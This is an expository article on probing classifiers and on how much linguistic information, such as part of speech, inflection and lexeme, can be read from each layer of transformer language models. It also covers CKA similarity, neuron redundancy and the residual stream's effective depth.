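# Linguistic information across transformer layers and what probing classifiers can show

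## Layers, probes and three meanings of redundancy

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts a linguistic property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the internal states of a larger language model. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model's weights. The language model computes its internal states in successive layers, so researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and compare the scores. For many properties, probes succeed in most layers, and researchers often describe such information as redundant. They disagree about whether the layers therefore perform the same function, where in the network the information arises, and whether the model uses it.

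### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a sequence of vectors and revise those vectors layer by layer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector. BERT, a Google model used in much of the probing literature, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its input vector for a token is the sum of three embeddings, one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two input segments it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). In the smaller version, BERT Base, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers.

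A layer makes two additions to each vector. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as sums, which in simplified notation are:

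h′ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ

hₗ = h′ + feedforwardₗ(h′)

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state, the vector it holds after layer l. The running sum that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that a hidden state therefore equals the initial vector plus every update from earlier components. By the end of a twelve-layer model, the vector for "blind" is its embedding plus 24 updates. This sum is exact in modern designs, which normalise the input to each block. Early transformers such as BERT normalise after each addition instead, so the sum holds only up to a recentring and rescaling at every step. A last matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to make its prediction.

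BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to the whole sentence in every layer. During training, 15% of the tokens are chosen at random, most of those are hidden, and the model predicts the originals. GPT models are decoders. They are trained to predict the next token, so each position can attend only to the current token and the ones before it.

A decoder computes the same hidden states for "love" in "love is blind" and "love thy neighbour" at every layer, because it uses only the current and preceding words, and these are identical in both phrases. A probe on that vector therefore can't distinguish the noun from the verb and can do no better than predict the more common one. In an encoder, which also uses the words that follow, the two vectors can differ from the first layer on.

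### A layer-wise probing experiment

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, followed the usual procedure on 25 models with up to eight billion parameters. They used the Universal Dependencies treebanks, a corpus in which each word has grammatical labels. They ran whole sentences through each fixed model and stored the target word's hidden state after every layer. Where the tokenizer had split a word, they kept the state of its last piece. They then trained new probes for each layer and measured their accuracy on examples they had not seen, which gave a curve of accuracy against depth.

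The simplest common probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row per label, b holds one number per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. The problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With two labels, a linear probe amounts to a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, with one label on each side. (Li and Subramani fitted their linear probe by ridge regression, which gives W in a single calculation.)

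A probe with one hidden layer can bend the boundary:

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe can, for example, predict a label that depends on whether two coordinates of h have the same sign, which no linear probe can do. It can also fit its training data more closely because it has more adjustable numbers. For a 768-number hidden state and 17 part-of-speech labels, a linear probe has 13,073, while a probe with the 64 hidden units that Li and Subramani used has 50,240.

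A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. One baseline always guesses the most common label. Another trains the same probe on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. A third trains it on a copy of the network with random weights, and can be surprisingly strong. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. Some researchers add a control task, which gives each word type a random label that a probe can only memorise. A property is *readable* at a layer if a named kind of probe predicts it from that layer better than a named baseline, so whether it counts as readable can depend on the choice of probe and baseline.

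### The linguistic tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, illustrate two standard tasks with the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". One of these, part-of-speech tagging, assigns each word a category. "Love" is a noun in both sentences, while "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. Most words are not very ambiguous in category, so a probe that can identify a word has most of the information it needs to tag it correctly.

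Dependency labelling means identifying the grammatical relation between two connected words. "Love" is the subject in the first sentence and the direct object in the second, although the word and its part of speech stay the same. Because the label describes a relation between two words, the probe normally receives the hidden states of both.

Two further tasks concern a single word's lexeme and its inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary entry behind the word, and the inflection is its grammatical form. The word "is", for example, has the lexeme *be* and a present-tense, singular inflection. In Li and Subramani's example, *walk* and *walked* share a lexeme, as do *jump* and *jumped*, while *walked* and *jumped* share an inflection. The tasks differ in difficulty because a language has a handful of inflectional categories but thousands of lexemes.

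The coreference task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. If the first sentence were extended to "love is blind, but it can hear", the correct answer would link "it" to "love". The word "it" alone doesn't show this link, so the model has to bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence.

### Readable, similar, dispensable

When researchers call layers redundant, they may mean that a property can be read from many of them, that their hidden states are similar, or that the model still works without some of them. Each of these claims requires different measurements to support it.

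Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured the first two. For readability they trained a linear probe on each layer and another on all the layers joined together, and counted a layer as redundant for a task if its probe kept 99% of the joint probe's performance. This is task-specific layer redundancy. For resemblance they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that involves no linguistic labels at all. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the same tokens at two layers, one token per row, with the average subtracted. Then

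CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either set of states, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues warn that layers which are redundant for a task need not be identical or represent the knowledge in a similar way.

Dispensability requires an intervention. The researcher skips or deletes the layer and checks whether the model's output changes.

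A toy model shows how much these meanings of redundancy can differ. It has two layers, and each hidden state consists of three numbers. After layer 1, the first number is 1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, the second is 10 for a capitalised word and −10 otherwise, and the third is 0. Layer 2 keeps the first number and sets the second to 0. It sets the third to 10 if the subject earlier in the sentence is singular and −10 if it is plural. The output step uses only the third number to choose between "is" and "are" as the next word. The hidden state of a capitalised noun after a singular subject therefore changes from (1, 10, 0) after layer 1 to (1, 0, 10) after layer 2.

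Only part of speech is redundant across these two layers. A linear probe can read it perfectly at both, since it needs only the first number. But if all eight combinations of features are equally common, the CKA between the layers is 1/10,001, because nearly all the variation is in the other two numbers. Layer 2 is also necessary, because without it the output step receives a zero and does no better than chance.

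The reverse can also happen. If layer 2 only sets the first number to zero, CKA is above 0.9999, but part of speech can no longer be read from layer 2.

Real models show similar gaps. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) found that in models with half their layers removed, the remaining layers still had high CKA with deep layers of the original model, but accuracy on the ARC question-answering tests had dropped to chance. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) studied how strongly one layer's computation depends on another's and found that neither similar states nor weak dependence guarantees that a layer is safe to remove. A layer that interacts little with the others may still make a large contribution of its own.

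Whether two layers are interchangeable can depend on the test used. *No Free Swap* (2026) compared copying one layer's weights into another's place with swapping the two layers, and found that the procedures can give different answers about which layers are equivalent. Different kinds of redundancy can still be related. *Skip-It?* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, defines geometric, functional and informational redundancy separately, then derives conditions under which a small geometric change implies functional and informational redundancy. The derivation applies to a given model only if its assumptions hold for that model.

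### From a probe's accuracy to a claim about the model

Probing began as a way to find out what information opaque vectors contain. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies of static word embeddings. In 2016 Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks, called them probes, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) studied networks that read nested arithmetic one symbol at a time. The classifiers tracked the intermediate results of a running total much better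 than those of a bracket-by-bracket calculation (correlations of 0.95 and 0.52), and the paper concluded that the network roughly followed the running-total strategy.

That conclusion goes from what a probe can read to what a network does, and each step is open to dispute. The first step is from readable to encoded. A probe may succeed because the hidden state identifies the word and the probe has learned the labels that go with it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the labels may be at fault. Adi and colleagues reasoned that if a classifier cannot learn a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe linear probes on a model of the board game Othello that reached only 62–75% accuracy when they had to tell black stones from white, and 99% when the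 labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone". Pimentel and colleagues object that the claim that a property is encoded is nearly empty if it means only that the information is there for some decoder, however complex, since BERT's hidden states contain as much of that information as the original sentence does.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), probes for sentence structure typically score highest in the middle layers. This peak might mean that the middle layers do the parsing, or it might equally mark the depth at which information from earlier layers becomes easiest to read. Alain and Bengio had already pointed out that layers cannot create information about the input, although they can make it more accessible to a linear classifier. In a transformer, however, a single token's representation can gain information from other tokens through attention. A rise in probe scores across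 layers may therefore reflect information from other tokens, a change in how existing information is encoded, or both.

The hardest inference to justify is from information being encoded to the model using it. Adi and colleagues found that the plain average of a sentence's word vectors predicts sentence length with 45–65% accuracy, against 20% for guessing the most common class. Averaging doesn't count words, but the average of many vectors tends to have a smaller norm than the average of a few, and the classifier picks that up. A language model could contain many by-products like this that no later layer depends on. Hupkes and colleagues nevertheless took high accuracy to indicate that the information is "indeed computed by the network". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that probing alone cannot show use, and that showing it requires altering the information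 and watching the model's behaviour, as erasure tests do. The results in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* give this view some support. Probe performance on syntax did not broadly predict how well models did on tests of syntax, and the performance of a control probe with no syntactic training task correlated strongly with results on one of those tests, which covered irregular word forms.

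## How many layers reveal the same linguistic property

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many layers of a model hold enough information for a task on their own. They compared BERT Base with XLNet Base, a 2019 model of similar size that learns to predict tokens one at a time in varying orders. Each model has 13 layers, including the embedding layer, which together produce 9,984 numbers for every token. Dalvi and colleagues call each number a neuron.

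### The oracle comparison

The researchers trained a probe, which they called the oracle, on all 13 layers together. A layer passed if its own probe came within 1% of the oracle's accuracy. For example, BERT's oracle identified the correct part of speech for 95.2% of words, so a single layer's probe had to reach 94.2%.

Four of the eleven tasks assign a tag to each word: part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging (which marks kinds of meaning), chunking (which divides a sentence into short phrases) and CCG supertagging (which marks how a word can combine with its neighbours). The other seven come from GLUE, a collection of tests on whole sentences or pairs of sentences. The table shows how many of the 13 layers passed in each model.

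| Task | What the probe predicts | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | one of 44 tags per word | 11 | 9 |
| Semantic tagging | one of 73 tags per word | 11 | 9 |
| CCG supertagging | one of 1,272 tags per word | 9 | 10 |
| Chunking | one of 22 tags per word | 8 | 7 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence is positive or negative | 5 | 6 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 2 | 5 |
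| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 2 | 6 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 2 | 6 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 2 | 8 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 2 | 4 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0 | 3 |

For part of speech, every BERT layer from the second to the twelfth passed, with accuracy peaking at 96.3% at layer 6. The embedding layer gave 89.6% and layer 1 gave 93.1%. Chunking and CCG supertagging, which depend more on a word's surroundings, first passed at layer 4. On RTE, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.7% at the embedding layer to 66.4% at layer 11, still below the 68.6% needed to pass.

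Dalvi and colleagues explain the difference between word tasks and sentence tasks by arguing that sentence tasks depend on relations between distant words, which only the higher layers capture. That is plausible, but the two groups of tasks also had different set-ups. For the word tasks, the researchers used the original models and read the hidden state of the word itself. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned the model, training all its weights further on the task, and then read the hidden state of one special token that the tokenizer adds to every input.

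In BERT's embedding layer, the special [CLS] token has the same vector for every sentence, so a probe always gives the same answer. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, it scored 31.8%. The token has to collect information from the other words through attention, and fine-tuning trains the model to represent the answer there in the last layer. A low layer count on these tasks therefore shows that the [CLS] token acquires the answer late. The other words' hidden states could contain much of the relevant information earlier, but this experiment did not test that.

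The study describes XLNet as more redundant than BERT. This is true on average over all eleven tasks, but only because of the sentence tasks, where 38 of XLNet's layer-task combinations passed, compared with 15 of BERT's. On the four word tasks, BERT had slightly more passes than XLNet, 39 compared with 35. XLNet's last layer failed all four word tasks, and the model's chunking accuracy fell from 94.2% at layer 6 to 85.9% at layer 12.

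### Similar layers

Layers that pass can still represent a property in different ways, so Dalvi and colleagues also compared the hidden states directly by computing CKA between every pair of layers on about 44,000 tokens of newspaper text.

Neighbouring layers were highly similar, especially low in the network, so the hidden states change in small steps. This is likely because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Layers 11 and 12 were much less similar to each other than other neighbouring layers were. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the last layer is specialised for the model's training objective.

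Despite this drop in similarity, part-of-speech accuracy in BERT barely changed between the two layers, from 95.4% to 95.1%. In XLNet, it fell from 94.6% to 92.0%.

High similarity can also mislead, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Li and Subramani measured how many directions account for 90% of the variance in a layer. In the middle layer of GPT-2 XL, a single direction out of 1,600 accounted for that much. Two layers that shared this direction could score close to 1 even if they differed in the other 1,599, yet a linear probe at that depth predicted a word's inflection with 97% accuracy. BERT Base needed about 450 of its 768 directions, so its CKA scores are less prone to this distortion.

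### Redundant neurons

Dalvi and colleagues then asked whether individual neurons duplicate one another. They computed the correlation r between every pair of neurons across the words in the data, and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|. Two neurons with a perfect negative correlation therefore count as duplicates, since a linear probe can reverse the sign. A clustering algorithm grouped neurons whose average distance stayed below a chosen limit. They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained a new probe on those neurons.

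With the limit at 0.7, about 85% of neurons could be discarded from both BERT and XLNet when averaged over all eleven tasks, and about 92% when averaged over the four word tasks, as calculated from the paper's detailed results. For BERT, average accuracy across the eleven tasks went from 88.3% to 88.2%. The paper reports 85% for BERT and 92% for XLNet, but the BERT figure averages all eleven tasks, while the XLNet figure averages only the word tasks, for which more neurons can be discarded.

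A limit of 0.7 is loose because it allows groups with an average correlation of only 0.3, and two neurons with that correlation share 9% of their variance. Many of the discarded neurons were therefore very different from the ones the researchers kept. With a limit of 0.3, which requires an average correlation of at least 0.7, they could discard about half of BERT's neurons on average across the tasks.

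The layer results also make the 92% reduction in neurons less surprising. On the word tasks, the procedure kept about 790 BERT neurons, roughly as many as there are in one layer. Discarding 12 of the 13 layers would also remove 92% of the neurons, and the probe on layer 6 alone had already beaten the oracle on part of speech. Accuracy on that task rose from 95.7% to 96.2% after the procedure removed neurons, presumably because a probe with fewer inputs is easier to fit.

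At the stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or nearby layers. Correlated neurons are therefore mostly close together, even where a property can be read from layers throughout the network.

A second method looked for the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a given task. It ranked neurons by their weights in a probe, then added them from the top until a new probe reached 97% of the oracle's accuracy. BERT needed 290 neurons for part of speech and 750 for chunking, but only 10 for QQP and 30 for MNLI. The sentence tasks are therefore more redundant than the word-level tasks when measured by neurons, although they are less redundant when measured by layers.

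Dalvi and colleagues suggest that word tasks need more neurons because the model has to store knowledge about every word. Fine-tuning probably also contributes. A model already trained to decide whether two questions match has reduced the problem to nearly a yes or no, which a probe can detect from a few neurons. The number of possible tags does not explain the pattern on its own, since chunking, with 22 tags, needed more than twice as many neurons as CCG supertagging, which has 1,272 tags and needed 330 neurons.

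The researchers used these results to reduce the computation needed for tagging. For part of speech, they ran only BERT's embedding layer and first two layers, which cut the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million, and then kept 300 neurons. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. On average, running fewer layers made the word tasks 2.8 times faster with BERT and 6.2 times faster with XLNet. The sentence tasks needed most of the network, so they became only 1.1 times faster with BERT and 1.6 times faster with XLNet.

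### Fine-tuning changes the pattern

The high counts for word tasks apply to models before fine-tuning. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure) on six GLUE tasks, then probed them for part of speech, chunks and semantic tags. BERT mostly kept this information up to layer 9 and lost some above it. In the other two models, the decline began around layer 5 and was much larger, exceeding 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

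Models fine-tuned on the smaller GLUE tasks for paraphrase, similarity or entailment kept more linguistic information in their higher layers than those fine-tuned on sentiment, QNLI or MNLI.

The same researchers ranked neurons by their importance to a part-of-speech probe and compared the top 5% with the bottom 5%. Before fine-tuning, the bottom neurons did nearly as well as the top ones in BERT (94.9% against 96.0%) and RoBERTa (95.3% against 96.7%). The gap was wider in XLNet (91.2% against 96.5%). After fine-tuning on QNLI, XLNet's top neurons still reached 94.7%, but its bottom neurons fell to 10.3%. BERT's bottom neurons stayed at or above 93.9% on all six tasks.

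So a network trained on a new objective can stop carrying a property through all its layers if the objective doesn't reward it, and two models with similar initial probe scores can differ greatly in how easily this happens. Durrani and colleagues connect this difference to the effect of removing layers. Removing the bottom six cut RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 86.4% to 61.6%, but BERT's only from 84.0% to 78.4%. They argue that BERT can still use linguistic information in its higher layers. Removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining ones inputs unlike those they were trained on, so some of the drop may not come from losing information about parts of speech or phrases.

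### Inflection and lexeme in newer models

BERT and XLNet are small by current standards. The models that Li and Subramani probed for inflection and lexeme include Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, and the languages include Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish as well as English. These are some of the English results for linear probes, as a proportion of words labelled correctly:

| Model | Property | First | 25% depth | Middle | 75% depth | Last |
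|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | inflection | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| BERT Base | lexeme | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | inflection | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | lexeme | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | inflection | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lexeme | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
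| Qwen2.5 7B | inflection | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | lexeme | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

Inflection accuracy was about 0.9 or higher at all five depths in every English model. Lexeme accuracy was lower at the last depth than at the first, though the drop varied widely between models. DeBERTa V3 Large, an encoder like BERT, lost two thirds of its initial accuracy. Llama lost 13%, and its accuracy rose again between the 50% and 75% depths.

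A high overall score for inflection can hide poor results on rare forms. Comparatives such as "faster" and superlatives such as "fastest" together make up about 1% of the English data. On average across BERT Base's layers, the linear probe identified 98% of plurals but only 76% of superlatives. The probe with a hidden layer identified 94% of superlatives, so the layers contained the information in a form that the linear probe often missed.

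In other languages, the lexeme curve can start low. For Russian, all four Qwen2.5 models scored 0.315 at the first depth, then rose to between 0.89 and 0.96 a quarter of the way through the layers before declining. The tokenizer is probably the reason. If it cuts a Russian word into several pieces, the last piece alone doesn't identify the word, and the model must bring in the earlier pieces through attention. That would also explain why models of different sizes started with the same score. A small model trained only on Russian, whose tokenizer suits the language better, started at 0.896.

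Li and Subramani's text and tables disagree on the Turkish results. In the text, lexeme accuracy with linear probes falls from 0.95 to 0.25, but in the tables the final linear scores are 0.61 to 0.80. Only the probes with a hidden layer ended between 0.23 and 0.44, and they did not reach 0.95 at any listed depth. These probes may have been too narrow, with 64 hidden units and about 14,600 training words to distinguish 3,776 lexemes. A similar gap appeared in English at the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the linear probe scored 0.530 and the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.075. When a simpler probe can still find the information, a low score like this is a failure of the probe.

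The number of classes also affects the comparison between the two properties. The English data has eight inflection types and 7,848 lexemes, so a probe had on average around 4,800 training examples per inflection type and about five per lexeme. Li and Subramani found that rare words were consistently the hardest to identify. This difference in difficulty must explain part of the gap between the curves, but it cannot explain the fall within a single lexeme curve, because the labels and the amount of training data are the same at every depth.

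Other distinctions may vary more from model to model. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate idiomatic from conventional sentences. Accuracy peaked late in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Gemma 3 1B it peaked at the input and then fell almost to chance. The study used only 40 sentences, so these results are suggestive at best.

### Attention outputs and training checkpoints

Li and Subramani tested where within a layer the information sits by training probes on the residual stream and on the output of the attention heads, averaged over all heads in the layer. Probes on the residual stream were more accurate for both inflection and lexeme, in encoders and decoders. This is consistent with much of the information in a hidden state being there before the layer's attention heads add anything. However, the averaging may exaggerate the gap, because it can cancel out information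 that different heads carry separately.

They also probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at successive stages of training. Inflection accuracy was high and nearly flat across layers from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while lexeme accuracy declined as training went on. They suggest that the models learn to abstract away from the identity of particular words.

The earliest Pythia checkpoint was saved after one training step, when the weights were still almost random, so it is much like a random-weights baseline. If a probe can already predict inflection well from that checkpoint, much of its accuracy on later checkpoints may come from recognising the word's form. Selectivity, which adjusts for what the probe can memorise, did increase with training.

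### How the cut-off changes the count

The number of layers that pass depends partly on the standard of comparison, because a weak oracle makes it easier for every layer to pass. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the oracle's inputs included all of layer 6, yet it scored 95.2% on part of speech, while layer 6 alone scored 96.3%. The oracle was probably harder to fit, since it had 13 times as many inputs as a single-layer probe but was trained on the same data for the same ten epochs.

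If a layer instead has to reach 99% of the best single layer's accuracy, BERT's count falls, by the paper's figures, from eleven layers to nine for part of speech, from eleven to seven for semantic tagging, from nine to five for CCG supertagging and from eight to four for chunking. XLNet's high count on QQP falls from eight layers to five.

A 1% allowance is also more lenient on easy tasks. For part of speech, BERT's embedding layer scores 89.6% without any context, and the best layer scores only 6.7 points higher. The allowance is just under one point, so a layer can fall within it while missing up to about a seventh of the improvement from context. For CCG supertagging, where the best layer adds 21.9 points, the allowance is only about a twenty-fifth of the improvement.

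The count for RTE depends on very few examples. BERT's best layer missed the threshold by about six of the 277 sentence pairs in the test set. Sampling error alone is close to three percentage points on a test set that small, so the finding that no BERT layer was sufficient for RTE could easily change with different sentence pairs.

In Li and Subramani's results for BERT Base, inflection accuracy is within 1% of its best value at only two of the five listed depths, but within 5% at all five. Lexeme accuracy is within either limit only at the first depth. The choice of limit therefore changes how many layers count as redundant, but BERT shows a contrast between the two properties under both limits. The contrast is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the lexeme probe still identifies three quarters of words at the last layer.

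The evidence indicates that linear probes can read word-level grammatical properties, such as part of speech and inflection, from most layers of a pretrained network. This makes it harder to say where such a property belongs. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) nevertheless assigns the traditional steps of language analysis to particular regions of the network, which requires a measure other than the number of layers where a probe succeeds.

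## Why information carries forward through the layers

Probes succeed at so many depths partly because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If fₗ stands for both of layer l's additions together, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ

If layer 3 writes a word's part of speech into this running sum, its contribution is still one of the terms at layer 12. Probes could therefore detect the part of speech at ten layers in a row, even though only one of those layers added it. They fail if a later layer cancels the contribution, or if later layers add so much along the same direction that the probes can no longer detect it.

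The same thing happens with dictionary learning, which describes a layer's hidden states as combinations of learned directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained separately for each layer can each learn the same persistent direction. In one example it cites, a dictionary spanning several layers replaced a chain of seven steps with features at the first layer.

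### How later layers drown or cancel a contribution

A made-up case illustrates drowning. A layer writes a label, +1 or −1, along one direction with strength s. Each of n later layers then adds unrelated noise with variance σ² along that direction. Independent variances add up, so the total noise has a standard deviation of σ√n. A probe that guesses the label from the sign of the result is right with probability

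accuracy = Φ(s / (σ√n))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If s = 3σ, accuracy is 99.9% after one layer, 93.3% after four and 84.1% after nine. The decline is slow because noise grows with the square root of the number of layers. After 36 layers the probe would still be right 69% of the time.

Real layers can preserve the label better than this. Updates along other directions don't affect it, however large they are. Layers can also add the label again. Suppose that each of n layers adds the label with strength s, along with independent noise with standard deviation σ. The signal then grows in proportion to n and the noise only to √n, so accuracy is Φ(s√n/σ). With s = σ, accuracy rises from 84.1% for one layer to 97.7% for four and 99.9% for nine. A flat accuracy curve could therefore come from one early contribution that later layers leave intact, or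 from a noisy one that they keep renewing.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how well a vector added to the residual stream survives in a trained model with GPT-2 Small's twelve-layer architecture. The vector had a chosen direction and a tenth of the typical length of a hidden state. Oskin added it at 10% of token positions and compared the final states with and without it. The cosine between the resulting change and the original direction would be 1 if the addition arrived unaltered. It was 0.11 for additions made before layer 2, and 0.33 to 0.81 for those made before layer 11, the last layer, counting from zero.

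An addition can still be present when the cosine is low, because the change in the final state also includes the later layers' responses to the addition, and those can become larger than the addition itself. For an addition made before layer 3, the cosine fell from 0.89 one layer later to 0.25 nine layers later. If the addition were still present at full strength, a cosine of 0.25 would mean that the responses were almost four times as long as the addition. Unlike the noise in the made-up case, the responses depend on what was there before, so a probe might be able to use them too.

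In the experiment, which used artificial additions, random directions survived best. Directions that played a larger part in the model's own computation changed more, so a linguistic property that the model uses may survive less well than a random direction.

Layers can also cancel earlier contributions. In a four-layer model studied in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023), the output of one first-layer attention head stayed almost whole in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote its negative and together removed about 91% of it. To check whether these heads were responding to the stored output, the researchers removed it from the values that the heads copy. After the third layer's attention step, 91% of the output then remained, compared with 12% in a normal run. This is one head in one small model,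 but any transformer could use the same mechanism. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feed-forward network can remove a stored unit-length vector exactly by reading it and adding its negative.

Ferrando and colleagues report that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several models, and they describe the hypothesis that some components remove old information. This growth harms a probe only when the added information varies along the directions the probe needs.

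Some properties do fade in later layers. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), probes classified Greek sentences into types that depend on the structure of a relative clause. Accuracy was above chance from the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards chance in the last layers.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified the input token very well in the earliest layers and less well in the middle. The probe's accuracy then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Accumulating noise alone can't explain the recovery, because independent noise never makes a label easier to read. Some later layers must have reduced the interference or written the token's identity again.

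Li and Subramani found that in BERT Base, the lexeme score fell between the first and last depths but the inflection score did not. Noise alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because noise in every direction would lower both scores. Later layers must either interfere more with information about the lexeme than with information about inflection, or keep renewing the information about inflection.

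### Similar states from unrelated updates

Addition also makes the hidden states of different layers resemble one another, even when every layer adds something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity to expect from this alone. Their measure combines the CKA scores of all pairs of layers in a model with L layers, leaving out the embedding layer. It simplifies to

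effective depth = L² / (sum of CKA over all L² pairs)

where the sum counts each layer with itself and every other pair in both orders. If all layers have identical states, every score is 1 and the effective depth is 1. If different layers have nothing in common, only the L scores of layers with themselves remain, and the effective depth is L.

Now suppose that the updates f₁, f₂, … are uncorrelated with one another and have the same covariance matrix Σ, and that the sum starts from zero. After l layers the state has covariance lΣ, and after m layers it has covariance mΣ. If l is smaller than m, the two states share exactly the first l updates, so the covariance between them is lΣ. In the formula for CKA, this gives

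CKA = ‖lΣ‖² / (‖lΣ‖ · ‖mΣ‖) = l/m

Layers 31 and 32 would therefore score 0.97, although layer 32 added something unrelated to everything before it.

The similarities of layer m with the layers below it are 1/m, 2/m and so on up to (m − 1)/m, which add up to (m − 1)/2. Summing over all layers gives L(L − 1)/4. Counting each pair in both orders doubles this to L(L − 1)/2, and the L scores of layers with themselves bring the total to L(L + 1)/2. The reference value is therefore

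effective depth = L² / (L(L + 1)/2) = 2L/(L + 1)

This is 1.85 for 12 layers, 1.97 for 64 layers, and below 2 for any number of layers. The architecture therefore produces a very low effective depth even when no two layers do the same thing.

The calculation does not fit every detail of real networks. It predicts that neighbouring layers are least alike at the bottom, where layers 1 and 2 would score only 0.5, but Dalvi and colleagues found that they were most alike there. A large starting embedding, which the calculation leaves out, would make the early layers more alike.

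### Sixteen models against the reference

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text through sixteen decoders and averaged each layer's hidden states over the tokens in each passage. Fifteen of the decoders had an effective depth 21% to 44% below the reference. The table shows seven of the sixteen.

| Model | Layers | Reference | Effective depth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 26% below |
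| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 44% below |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 18% above |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% below |

Gemma 3 12B is the exception because of how the researchers averaged the states. At layer 7, the vector of the first token in a passage is up to 11 times as long as the others, so it dominates the average. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled all token vectors to the same length before averaging, Gemma ended up 34% below the reference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector reaches 310 times the length of the others, and the same correction moved that model from 24% to 41% below the reference. All sixteen models were below the reference after this correction, and also after a different one that removed the direction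 of greatest variance from each layer.

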